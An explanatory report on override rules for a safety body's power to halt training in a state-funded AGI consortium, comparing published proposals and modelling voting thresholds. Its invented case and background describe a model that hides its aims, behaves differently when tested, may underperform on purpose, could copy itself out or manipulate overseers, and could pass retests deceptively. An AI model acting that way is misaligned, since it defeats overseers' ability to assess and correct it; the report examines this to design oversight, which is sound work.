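# Override rules for a safety veto in a state-funded AGI consortium

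## The consortium, the safety body and the power to halt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, though definitions vary. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) describes it as human-level performance on most or all cognitive tasks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also requires the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the human experts who do them now. Forethought notes that some people use the term for much less capable systems.

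Private companies do most of the work towards AGI. Several proposals would instead have governments develop it through a consortium, a project that several states fund, own and oversee jointly. Two older models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, a satellite organisation. According to Chatham House, CERN supplies equipment too expensive for most countries to build alone. Intelsat began as a joint project of governments and was privatised in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as evidence that states can build a commercially valuable technology together.

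The nearest thing to an AI consortium is the European Future AI Initiative, a joint laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. It combines public computing power with private investment, according to the French president's office (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026), so states pay for only part of it. The laboratory will work on frontier models, the most capable of their time. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

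One reason to pool the effort is that a joint project might be able to pause, though someone would still have to decide when. Forethought thinks a coalition might have a larger lead over its competitors than a single country would, and that being able to pause would be very valuable, even for only a few months at a time. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* and propose banning advanced AI development everywhere else, partly so that the one permitted project can wait for safety research to catch up.

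### Why the experts sit apart from the delegates

The obvious candidates are the funding states, which pay for the consortium and vote on its governing board. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a board should consist of political representatives rather than scientists, because AI is a political matter and a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. But a delegate from a foreign ministry cannot easily tell whether a model is dangerous. The paper therefore also proposes appointing independent experts, so that delegates do not have to rely on the project's staff for information about their own work.

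The second reason concerns incentives. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) worries that, without safeguards, an organisation in a hurry tends to favour the people whose safety assessments are least conservative. If tests are inconclusive and a rival is close, its leaders may accept some risk of catastrophe. The paper is about a project run by the US government alone, but the same worry applies to a consortium. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which distinguished assessing a risk (how large is it?) from managing it (what should we give up to reduce it?). Managing a risk involves value judgements, and when the same people do both, the decision they want to make can bias their estimate of the risk. The Council did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other, but Hastings-Woodhouse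 thinks the stakes in AGI justify a team that only estimates risk.

A safety body is a group of technical experts inside the consortium with the power to judge whether work is safe to continue. A halt is the body's order to stop a training run or deployment, or its refusal to permit the next step. An override is a decision by the funding states, under the consortium's rules, to continue the work despite a halt.

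Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that no clear line divides technical safety from strategy. How much risk is acceptable, for example, depends partly on how close the competition is. Choosing the experts is also difficult, because the choice may partly determine the safety body's conclusions. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how worried they were.

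### An invented case

Suppose a consortium founded by nine states is carrying out a frontier training run, a long computation on thousands of chips in which a new model acquires its abilities. Partway through, the safety body's tests suggest that the model hides its aims. It behaves well when there are signs of testing and rather differently when there are none. The safety body halts the run. The nine governments believe that a rival project is about 90 days behind.

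The halt comes during training because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a powerful enough model could do harm before training ends, for instance by copying itself out of the data centre or manipulating the people who oversee it. Pausing a run is technically simple, so although the nine states lose time and leave machines idle, they can resume the work later.

The delegates also have no quick way to confirm or rule out the suspicion raised by the test result. Researchers have evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, and that they may underperform on purpose or conceal their goals. Reassuring results from a second round of tests would not prove much, because a model that hides its aims would also pass. But the first round could have been a false alarm.

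The 90-day lead is also a guess, and fictional scenarios use different gaps. *AI 2027* puts the leading company's competitors three to nine months behind, while AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two of them one month behind. If the estimate in the invented case is right and the rival keeps its pace, a 30-day halt uses up a third of the lead, but it would use up the whole lead if the true gap were 30 days.

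### Stopping work and withholding approval

People use the word "veto" for two different powers.

The power to halt can include stopping work already under way. Toyota gives this power to everyone on its production lines. A worker who suspects a fault can pull a cable, and production stops while somebody looks into it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants something similar for AI, so that even a junior engineer could briefly halt a training run.

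The other power is to withhold approval for the next step. Nuclear regulators have this power: nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence, and in the United States a designer has to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similar checkpoints before training starts, after its first and largest phase, before the project's own staff begin to use the model, and whenever the model is to gain access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. An expert board would have to approve it by a supermajority (a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds).

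If the safety body does not act, work continues when the body only has the power to halt it, but waits when the body must approve it first.

Suppose the safety body has twelve members and needs eight votes to act, and seven members think the model is dangerous while five think it is fine. The outcome then depends on whether the rule gives the body a power to stop training or a power to approve it. Under a power to stop, the seven are one vote short and training continues. If training needs the body's approval, the five are three votes short and it does not continue. The rule also decides the outcome when vacant seats or undecided members leave neither side with eight votes.

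Requiring approval also moves the burden of proof from the safety body to the developers. To stop a run, the safety body needs evidence of danger, which a model that hides its aims is good at concealing. To get approval, the developers need convincing evidence of safety, which such a model makes hard to supply. That seems to favour approval, but an approval power alone doesn't let the safety body act between checkpoints, which is when the trouble appears in the invented case. Hausenloy and colleagues want both powers, with methods to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities and a rule against building more capable systems until the existing ones are proven safe.

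To override a stop order, the funding states cancel the safety body's decision, but to override a withheld approval, they have to approve the next step themselves and so take responsibility for the claim that it may go ahead.

Real designs can blur the two rules. Hastings-Woodhouse would require more senior sign-off the longer a pause lasts, which suggests that a pause ends unless someone renews it. But the same paper lists resuming training after a pause among the decisions that might need a supermajority, which suggests that the pause continues unless someone ends it. If a board lacked the votes either to renew a pause or to end it, its charter would need to specify which rule applies.

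### From advice to an absolute veto

A safety body's authority depends on what the funding states must do to proceed against its judgement. The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| What the safety body can issue | What the funding states must do to carry on | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Work continues |
| Advice that they must answer in writing | Write a reply | Work continues, but they have broken the duty to reply |
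| A halt with a lapse rule | Let the deadline pass without confirming the halt | Work resumes at the deadline |
| A delaying veto | Wait out a fixed period, then vote to lift the halt | The halt stays |
| A halt that only a supermajority can lift | Win the required share of votes | The halt stays |
| An absolute veto | They have no lawful way; only the safety body can lift the halt | The halt stays |

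The bodies in the first two rows can advise but cannot halt work. Petropoulos and colleagues propose boards of the first kind, which advise while the member countries keep ultimate control. As an example of the second, Hastings-Woodhouse describes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US agency of up to five members that oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

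The lapse rule and the delaying veto are easy to confuse because both set a fixed period, which we can take to be 30 days in the invented case. Under the lapse rule, the run restarts on day 31 unless the nine states have voted to keep it stopped, so a government that wants training to resume can get its way by doing nothing. Under the delaying veto, the run stays stopped on day 31, but a vote to restart it becomes possible. Someone has to call that vote, and a majority has to go on record in favor of restarting a model that may be hiding its aims.

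The table ranks the rules only roughly by strength, because the numbers in each rule also matter. A 200-day delaying veto would last more than twice as long as the 90-day lead, whereas nine governments that already agree could pass a two-thirds vote in an afternoon. A charter might also combine rules, allowing an override only by two thirds of the votes, only after 30 days, and only if the states that vote for it explain why. That last condition is a published-reasons rule, which requires the governments to state their reasons in writing to a named audience, such as their parliaments or the public. Unlike the duty to answer advice, this rule gives the override no force until the statement exists.

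### A state's veto on the board

All of this concerns the safety body's veto. A single state may hold a veto as well, and it works quite differently.

Consortium proposals tend to use weighted voting, usually in proportion to what each state invests. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes and require two thirds for major decisions. The other members would have only 48% between them, so no major decision could pass without the United States. A state with a blocking share can use it for any reason, including money, trade or an unrelated dispute, whereas a safety body is supposed to act only on technical grounds.

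The safety body's veto also stops the work itself, while the state's veto stops a decision of the board. Since an override is a decision of the board, a state can use its veto to keep a halt in place. If lifting a halt takes two thirds of the votes, a state with more than a third can do this alone, although it could never have ordered the halt. Forethought does also suggest kill switches in the data centres, within reach of the leaders of every founding state, which would stop work directly. But their purpose is to keep the United States from taking over the project, not to guard against an unsafe model.

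### The dilemma

If a simple majority can lift a halt on the day it begins, the safety body's veto is weak and may fail in the very situation that led the governments to create the body. Such a veto might work well in a quiet year, when the safety body halts something minor, few people object, and the engineers fix the problem. In the invented case, the nine states have spent a great deal of money, the evidence is ambiguous, and each day of waiting brings the rival a day closer. The governments then have strong reasons to look for the votes to lift the halt, and they do not need many.

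An absolute veto has the opposite problem. The nine governments might never agree to it, since it would let a committee of experts shut down a project they paid for, with no remedy if the experts were wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions that insiders might sabotage a project under the guise of safety concerns. Or the governments might agree to the veto and then, with the rival 90 days away, restart the run regardless, dissolve the safety body, or leave the consortium and carry on elsewhere. Ending or ignoring a halt outside the rules in this way is called abandonment, and it requires no supermajority, waiting period or published reasons.

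Rules between those two extremes permit an override but make it harder, by requiring more votes, adding delay, and exposing those responsible to scrutiny and reputational damage. Overriding must be hard enough to protect a justified halt, but not so hard that abandoning the arrangement looks easier.

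## What published proposals say about overruling a safety body

Hausenloy and colleagues, Petropoulos and colleagues, Hastings-Woodhouse, and Forethought have each published a plan for building AGI under public control. None of the four plans includes a procedure for governments to overrule a halt ordered by experts, and two never give experts the power to order one. The most detailed rules for reversing a technical body's decision are in draft treaties that would restrict AI development instead of pooling it.

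### Projects in which the governments decide

The plain-English draft treaty that accompanies Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan has no safety body. Its only expert committee would decide whether a system counts as AGI, if the members needed a ruling. The preamble includes a promise of extensive testing to keep the risk of losing control low, but the draft doesn't assign anyone to judge the results.

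The project would instead follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a developer must have before training or using more capable models. Members with two thirds of the votes would have to agree on the policy. The policy could require the project to stop, but the draft leaves open who would apply it. The two-thirds rule for major decisions covers deploying a model and enforcing the organisation's agreements, but not pausing or resuming a training run. Any other decision needs only a simple majority.

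Suppose the nine states in the invented case were bound by this treaty and tests suggested that the model was hiding its aims. If a pause is an ordinary decision, a simple majority could order it and end it the same day, and the United States alone would hold that majority. If a pause counts as enforcing the scaling policy, stopping a run that breaks the policy takes two thirds of the votes, so a minority could keep a dangerous run going. Forethought's main text also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision, a condition the draft treaty omits. But Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so these may just be unfilled gaps.

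A scaling policy can also include exceptions to its own requirements. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which let the AI company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. If the nine states copied that clause, they could proceed without an override vote if they concluded that a rival was getting ahead.

Petropoulos and colleagues, writing for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, provide for independent experts. Their Scaling and Deployment Board is the closest thing in the plan to a safety body. The project's Executive Director has no authority over the board, which advises on whether to build larger models and helps write a Safety and Security Framework that sets stricter standards as models become more capable. Together with the project's Director of Security, the board would also make sure staff follow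 the framework day to day.

A board of state representatives would have the final say, and the European Commission might get an extra seat to break ties. The board would approve the framework and any significant increase in scale. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it has invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority, whose size the founding members would negotiate later. The state representatives would also choose the first members of the expert board.

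A minority of governments could therefore block a larger model, but the board of experts could not, even if it were unanimous. In the hypothetical case, the governments have already approved the run. The experts could report their findings and press the project's managers to stop the machines, but the managers, who control daily operations, could also restart them.

Petropoulos and colleagues write that the state representatives approve scaling decisions "proposed by" the expert board. If the representatives can act only on such a proposal, the experts may be able to block a larger model by never proposing it. But elsewhere the blueprint describes the board's recommendations as advisory, which suggests that the representatives could go ahead anyway.

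The blueprint also proposes a Responsible Governance Plan, which could give the experts more power later. The plan would list changes to the project's own governance that take effect when models reach certain capabilities. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that such changes would otherwise have to happen under enormous pressure. The founders could use the plan to give the expert board a power to halt once models pass some threshold, agreeing to it before any particular halt was in dispute. The state representatives would still have to approve the plan and could presumably change it.

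### Stopping until someone shows that the model is safe

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium, MAGIC, that would have to prove its models safe before building more capable ones. It would start with models about as capable as the largest of the day, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, using designs that people can understand and keep within limits. If it could not prove these models safe, it would stop building and wait for "new evidence and breakthroughs".

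Taken literally, this rule is as strict as an absolute veto, because no vote can restart the work. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who decides whether a result amounts to proof. If the scientists decide, they hold an absolute veto. If delegates of the member states decide by simple majority, they can resume the work by declaring a modest result a breakthrough, so the rule protects very little. The wait could also be long, since Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safety research may be slow. Their worldwide ban on rival projects would make waiting bearable, but the nine states in the invented case have no such ban.

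Other proposals for a joint laboratory have a similar gap or avoid it by setting a number. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several. The framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Somebody would again have to decide what is adequate.

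The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, proposed by Tolga Bilge in 2023, limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of test results.

A fixed compute ceiling avoids arguments about whether a particular model is dangerous, because the laboratory only has to count the compute it uses. However, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so someone has to revise the ceiling, and whoever can revise it can also raise it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, borrows from Bilge's treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its member states would meet in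 Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Governments would then control the limit, but a yearly meeting is of little use to anyone who wants a decision within 90 days.

Hastings-Woodhouse is the only one of the four to specify who would judge the evidence and to give them binding power. Under this proposal, an act of Congress would set up a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority to permit or forbid training larger models and using new models inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid repeating what happened with the Interim Committee, which advised the US president on nuclear energy in 1945. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and it did not have to follow their recommendations.

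The plan is also the most specific about the first hours of a halt. An engineer who suspects an extreme and imminent danger contacts a designated colleague, who stops the run without needing anyone else's permission. While on duty, this colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the teams that check compliance and estimate risk. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board then decides whether to extend the pause or resume training. Before training restarts, the technical staff must present the board with a safety case.

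Hastings-Woodhouse considers a slower alternative in which staff can only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team quickly reviews the request. This would make sabotage harder, but a dangerous run would continue during the review. Hastings-Woodhouse does not think anyone can yet rule out a model that improves itself drastically within hours or even minutes, so the most cautious policy is to stop first and require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

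Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the US president can also order a halt, but only the board can end one, possibly by a supermajority. The paper doesn't specify the size of the board or the supermajority, but it suggests modelling appointments on two US nuclear bodies that have up to five members each. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, resuming a run would take four votes, so two experts with doubts could keep it stopped indefinitely.

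This comes close to an absolute veto. Congress could still change the law that created the board, and if appointments follow the nuclear model, the president would nominate its members. But these are slow ways to end a particular halt, and a consortium of nine countries couldn't use them because it has no common legislature or president.

Hastings-Woodhouse expects the board to use this power often. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and developers may be able to train such models before anyone learns how. Pauses are therefore likely, and a government that accepted such a board and followed the rules would in effect delay AGI until researchers make scientific breakthroughs.

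### Thirty days to confirm a stricter limit

The draft treaties have the opposite aim. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that if anyone built superintelligence (AI more capable than people at every mental task) with current methods, it would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes a proposed treaty to prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

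The treaty would create an agency with a technical staff under a Director-General. An Executive Council of 15 governments would oversee the agency. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each would have one vote, and the permanent members would have no veto.

Normally the Director-General proposes changes to the technical rules and the council approves them. But if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training compute, the size at which a cluster of chips comes under the treaty, and the boundaries of restricted research. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, such a change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. The Director-General first tries to get a consensus. If there is none after 24 hours, the council votes, and the change stays in force if a majority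 of the members present and voting support it.

Lowering the compute limit in effect halts every training run above the new limit. The If Anyone Builds It treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without the agency's authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a laboratory could not safely ignore the new limit for 30 days and hope for a favourable vote.

Under the clause, a limit ends on day 30 unless the council confirms it, so governments that dislike a limit benefit from delay. The council needs a quorum of two thirds, or ten of its 15 members, to vote. If all 15 vote, eight votes are enough to confirm or reject a limit. But if six members stay away, the council cannot vote and the limit ends without any government going on record against it. A consortium that copied the clause could prevent this by keeping a halt in force whenever the council fails to reach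 a quorum.

The draft does not specify when the 24 hours begin, so a council that met immediately might vote on the second day. It also leaves unclear whether a rejection would end the change at once or only on day 30, so the Director-General's decision might last little more than a day or be secure for a month. Dismissing the Director-General is harder than rejecting the decision, because dismissal takes a two-thirds majority.

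The clause might also work differently in a consortium. The governments on the agency's council have signed a treaty to prevent superintelligence, so they would probably be inclined to confirm a stricter limit. A consortium's funding states have paid to build AGI and lose money every day work is halted, so under the same 30-day and majority rules they could easily decline to confirm it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, propose almost the same clause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But their council would at first include only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new decision. After 30 days, either government could end a stricter limit by refusing to confirm it.

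Each council member can veto decisions of the technical body, which the Director-General heads. Scher and colleagues do not say whether this veto applies during the first 30 days. If it does, either of the two governments could end an emergency limit by objecting to it before the 30 days are up.

### Restarting a single training run

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues also covers individual training runs, so it can deal with one suspicious model without limiting everyone. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. It allows supervised runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but an American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve each run in writing before it starts. If the technical body later sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause the run, or a whole class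 of runs, until it considers them safe.

Either government can veto such a pause, as it can any decision of the technical body. If nobody acts, the pause continues, because it has no deadline, and in that respect it seems stronger than the 30-day limits. Read literally, the agreement would let the United States restart an American run that the technical body had just stopped, and let China do the same for a Chinese one. It has no special rule for a government with a stake in the paused run. Scher and colleagues also don't say whether the inspectors would have to approve the run again. If they would, the other country's inspector could still refuse. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps both the power to pause and the veto.

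This arrangement gives the technical body much less power than a halt that only a supermajority can lift, because one government's objection is enough to overrule it. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think that no agreement can work without both countries, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests. The governments' veto also protects the restrictions in some cases. For example, if the technical body wanted to exempt a large medical project from the training limit, either government could block the exemption.

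*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar view of what large states will demand. It discusses how states could jointly update rules built into AI chips. Under one option, an update needs *k* of *n* votes. If a major state could not block an update alone, the others could combine against it, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses. Major states would therefore probably each insist on a veto over updates. They might accept a supermajority instead if they were unsure enough about which of them would be outvoted.

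A state with a veto can keep a halt in place if governments must vote to lift it, but can end the halt alone if they must vote to extend it, as with the 30-day limits. A consortium that has to give its largest funder a blocking share can still choose which of these votes its rules require.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that gives governments no vote on whether to pause a model's development. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set the compute threshold above which the treaty applies and decide how often to test models during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international research institute, so a consortium would also have to pause.

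The treaty has no appeal, override or time limit, so on paper it creates an absolute veto from outside the project, but governments would have to enforce the pause. It also has no rule for disagreements among the institutes. For example, the British institute might find a model unacceptable while the American one finds it safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to carry out the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The most important verdict could therefore come from a public body of the state that stands to lose most from a pause.

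The kind of evidence that would persuade a reluctant government therefore matters. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests designing tests by working backwards from a result that would leave policymakers in no doubt. One example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence of safety. In the invented case, Righetti's approach would suit a delegate who wants strong proof before losing 30 days. Under Miotti and Wasil's approach, the run would stay stopped, and delegates who wanted to restart it without evidence of safety would have to explain why.

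### The proposals compared

Of the seven proposals in the table, only the *If Anyone Builds It* draft specifies who can act, who can undo the action, by what vote and by when. Those rules cover general limits, not a single training run. None of the provisions requires governments to give reasons for ending a halt.

| Proposal | Who can halt | Who can lift the halt | By what vote | How fast | Place on the scale |
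|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Intelsat for AGI) | The member governments | The member governments | Simple majority or two thirds, depending on how they class the decision | No period set | No safety body |
| Petropoulos and colleagues (CERN for AI) | Project managers for daily work; governments by refusing to approve a larger model | The same managers or governments | Weighted supermajority for major steps, size still open | No period set | Advice |
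| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Nobody named | Nobody named | None given | When new evidence arrives | Anything from a weak veto to an absolute one |
| Hastings-Woodhouse (US project) | Any member of technical staff at first, then the expert board; also the president | The expert board | Possibly a supermajority of the board | The board takes over within hours; no end date | Close to an absolute veto |
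| If Anyone Builds It (draft treaty) | The Director-General, by tightening a general limit | The council, by failing to confirm the limit | Keeping the limit takes a majority of those present and voting | 30 days | Lapse rule |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI agreement) | The technical body for single runs; the Director-General for general limits | The technical body, or any one council member | One veto is enough | No deadline for a paused run; 30 days for a general limit | A halt that one government can lift |
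| Scholefield and colleagues (Conditional AI Safety Treaty) | Safety institutes judge the risk and governments enforce the pause | Nobody named | None given | No period set | Absolute veto on paper |

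## Override by supermajority

If the funding states need a supermajority to lift a halt, a large enough minority can keep it in place. For example, if nine states have one vote each and an override needs six votes, any four states can block it.

The charter has to specify whether an override needs two thirds of all the votes or two thirds of the votes cast. If three of the nine states abstain, two thirds of all the votes is still six, so every other state has to agree, while two thirds of the votes cast is only four. Under the second rule, a government that wants the run to restart but would rather not go on record could help by abstaining. A charter meant to protect halts should require two thirds of all the votes.

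### Who holds the votes

Unequal votes make it harder to tell how demanding a threshold is. Forethought would divide votes by equity in the project. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would share 15%, or about 1.9% each if split evenly. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Countries or companies could later buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

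If countries buy the whole 23% and every share votes, the United States and the eight other founders will together have 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than a two-thirds majority requires. If one of the eight refused to support an override, the rest would probably need votes from outside the group. The United States could also reach two-thirds without any of the other founders, because it needs only about 14.7 percentage points from other members and the countries outside the founding group hold 33.

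If companies buy the 23% instead, those shares don't count, so the United States has 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%. One government can then meet a threshold that was supposed to require broad agreement. The same thing could happen in the project's first months, because Forethought wants to sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares may not carry votes. But companies would have to hold at least 22 of the 23 points. If other countries bought two, the United States would need an ally.

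It is also unclear whether the countries that receive the 10% of shares can vote with them. These countries may not have invested anything, but a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment. The table gives the results for each reading.

| Which shares vote | United States alone | United States and all other founders |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | 67% |
| All but the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
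| All but the 23%, because companies hold it | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two rows, a two-thirds rule on its own does not constrain the United States. Forethought's second test, which requires the consent of two thirds of the founding members, would constrain it because each of the nine founders counts once. The United States would need five others to agree, however many shares it held. Any four of the others could block a decision, even if they owned only 7.5% of the project between them. The draft treaty omits this test, so the United States could pass major decisions alone once companies had bought the shares.

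Forethought also suggests a technical version of the second test. If it proves feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Two thirds of the founders would have to consent before the weights could be decrypted. If the consortium stored the saved copy of a halted run this way, six governments would have to cooperate before anyone could restart it, whatever the voting rules allowed.

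Under the current draft, however, neither test covers resuming a halted run, so the United States could order a resumption with its 52% of the votes. Once the treaty was in force, extending the tests to cover resumption would require two thirds of the votes, because amending the treaty is a major decision. The other founders would do better to insist on this change before they sign.

The original Intelsat had a rule that avoids some of these problems. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964, and its share could not fall below 50.5% as new members joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5% from other members. Because the rule required votes beyond those of the largest member, the United States could not satisfy it alone, however the shares changed. For some decisions, including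 budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they rarely disagreed or because the threshold made the United States negotiate before it called a vote. From 1973, new agreements capped the American share of the vote at 40%. In an AGI consortium with a two-thirds rule, a member with 40% of the vote could block an override alone but would need substantial support from other members to pass one.

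### What a higher threshold filters out

Raising the threshold blocks more mistaken overrides, but also more justified ones. Whether a higher threshold is better overall depends on how well governments can tell a false alarm from a real danger.

Suppose nine states have one vote each and decide independently. Each backs an override with probability *p*, which is 0.7 if the halt is a false alarm and 0.4 if it is right. These invented numbers describe governments that judge the evidence somewhat better than chance but are often wrong. The chance of at least *k* votes for an override is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to 9, of C(9, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *i*), where C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* states out of nine.

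| Votes needed to lift a halt | False alarms that governments lift | Justified halts that governments lift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 27% |
| 6 | 73% | 10% |
| 7 | 46% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.03% |

Small differences in judgement add up over nine votes. A single state is less than twice as likely to back a good override as a bad one, but a rule requiring six votes passes good overrides about seven times as often as bad ones. Requiring seven votes raises the ratio to more than 18.

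The tradeoff also worsens with each extra vote required. Raising the threshold from five votes to six prevents about 17 more bad overrides per 100 justified halts, but blocks about 17 more good ones per 100 false alarms. Raising it from six to seven prevents only about seven more bad overrides and blocks 27 more good ones. Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all bad overrides, but it leaves 96% of mistaken halts in place, so the veto is nearly absolute.

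The right threshold also depends on how often the safety body's halts are justified. If half are justified, about 23% of overrides under a five-vote rule are mistakes, compared with 12% under a six-vote rule and 5% under a seven-vote rule. If nine in ten are justified, there are few false alarms to override, so 73% of overrides are mistakes under a five-vote rule and a third are mistakes under a seven-vote rule. If only one in ten is justified, about 3% of overrides under a simple majority rule are mistakes, and there is little reason to require more votes. Founders who trust their experts should therefore want a higher threshold than founders who expect many false alarms.

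Unequal votes make an override vote worse at separating false alarms from justified halts. If the United States can lift a halt with its 52%, the other eight founders' opinions don't matter. The result is the same as asking one government: 70% of false alarms end, but so do 40% of justified halts. Suppose instead that the United States holds two thirds of the votes but also needs the support of five other founders. Then 56% of false alarms end, along with 7% of justified halts. In this example, requiring that support, which the draft treaty does not do, would prevent more than four fifths of the overrides of justified halts.

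### When governments do not judge separately

The calculation assumes that, given the facts, the states form their opinions independently. But the nine governments would get much of their information from the same sources. They would all receive the safety body's test results. The estimate that a rival is 90 days behind might come from one country's intelligence service and reach the other eight as a briefing.

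Forethought's choice of founders makes this more likely. Five of the nine are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), included partly because they already share sensitive information. This sharing should help keep the project secure, but it also means several votes may rest on a single report.

In the extreme case, all nine states read the same briefing and draw the same conclusion, so they all vote the same way. Every threshold from five to nine votes then passes 70% of good overrides and 40% of bad ones, and even a unanimous vote contains no more information than a single state's vote.

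In a less extreme case, the United States and five allies always vote together, while the other three states decide separately. The bloc can meet a six-vote threshold by itself, so that rule passes 40% of bad overrides instead of 10%. A seven-vote rule passes 31% instead of 2.5%, because the bloc needs only one of the other three states to agree. To bring bad overrides back below 3%, the charter would have to require all nine votes, which would pass only 24% of good overrides.

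Pressure could produce such a bloc even when the allies privately disagree. The United States would host half the project's computing power, and the other founders depend on it for much besides AI. A small state that thought the halt was right might still vote for the restart because it feared the consequences of casting the blocking vote.

A model that hides its aims could also mislead all nine governments at once, without coercing any of them, by passing a second round of tests. If this raised each state's probability of backing an override from 0.4 to 0.7 even though the halt was justified, the override would get the required six votes 73% of the time.

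A consortium can reduce some of this dependence by letting each government send its own technical advisers to examine the evidence before the vote. The charter could give all of them access to the test data instead of a summary. These measures would do little about alliance pressure. A rule that counts founders, or requires votes from outside the largest funder's bloc, addresses that pressure more directly, provided that the drafters can predict which governments will be in the bloc.

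### Five votes out of seven

The US Endangered Species Act has a supermajority rule for overruling experts. The Act forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or authorise anything likely to threaten the survival of a protected species. Before they act, agencies must consult government wildlife specialists, whose written opinion can in effect stop a dam or a timber sale. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad because it can decide whether a species survives, can still exempt the project by a supermajority vote.

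The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation* reproduces the law that governs the seven-member Endangered Species Committee. Six members are federal officials, such as the Secretary of the Interior and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and the seventh seat goes to the affected states. Exempting a project requires five votes cast in person, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The five must also find that there is no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of options that would spare the species.

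The committee has seldom used this power. In 1979 it let the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming go ahead, with measures to protect whooping crane habitat. It refused to exempt a dam in Tennessee, but Congress then passed a law allowing it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that applicants had filed four more petitions since then and that the committee had not ruled on any of them.

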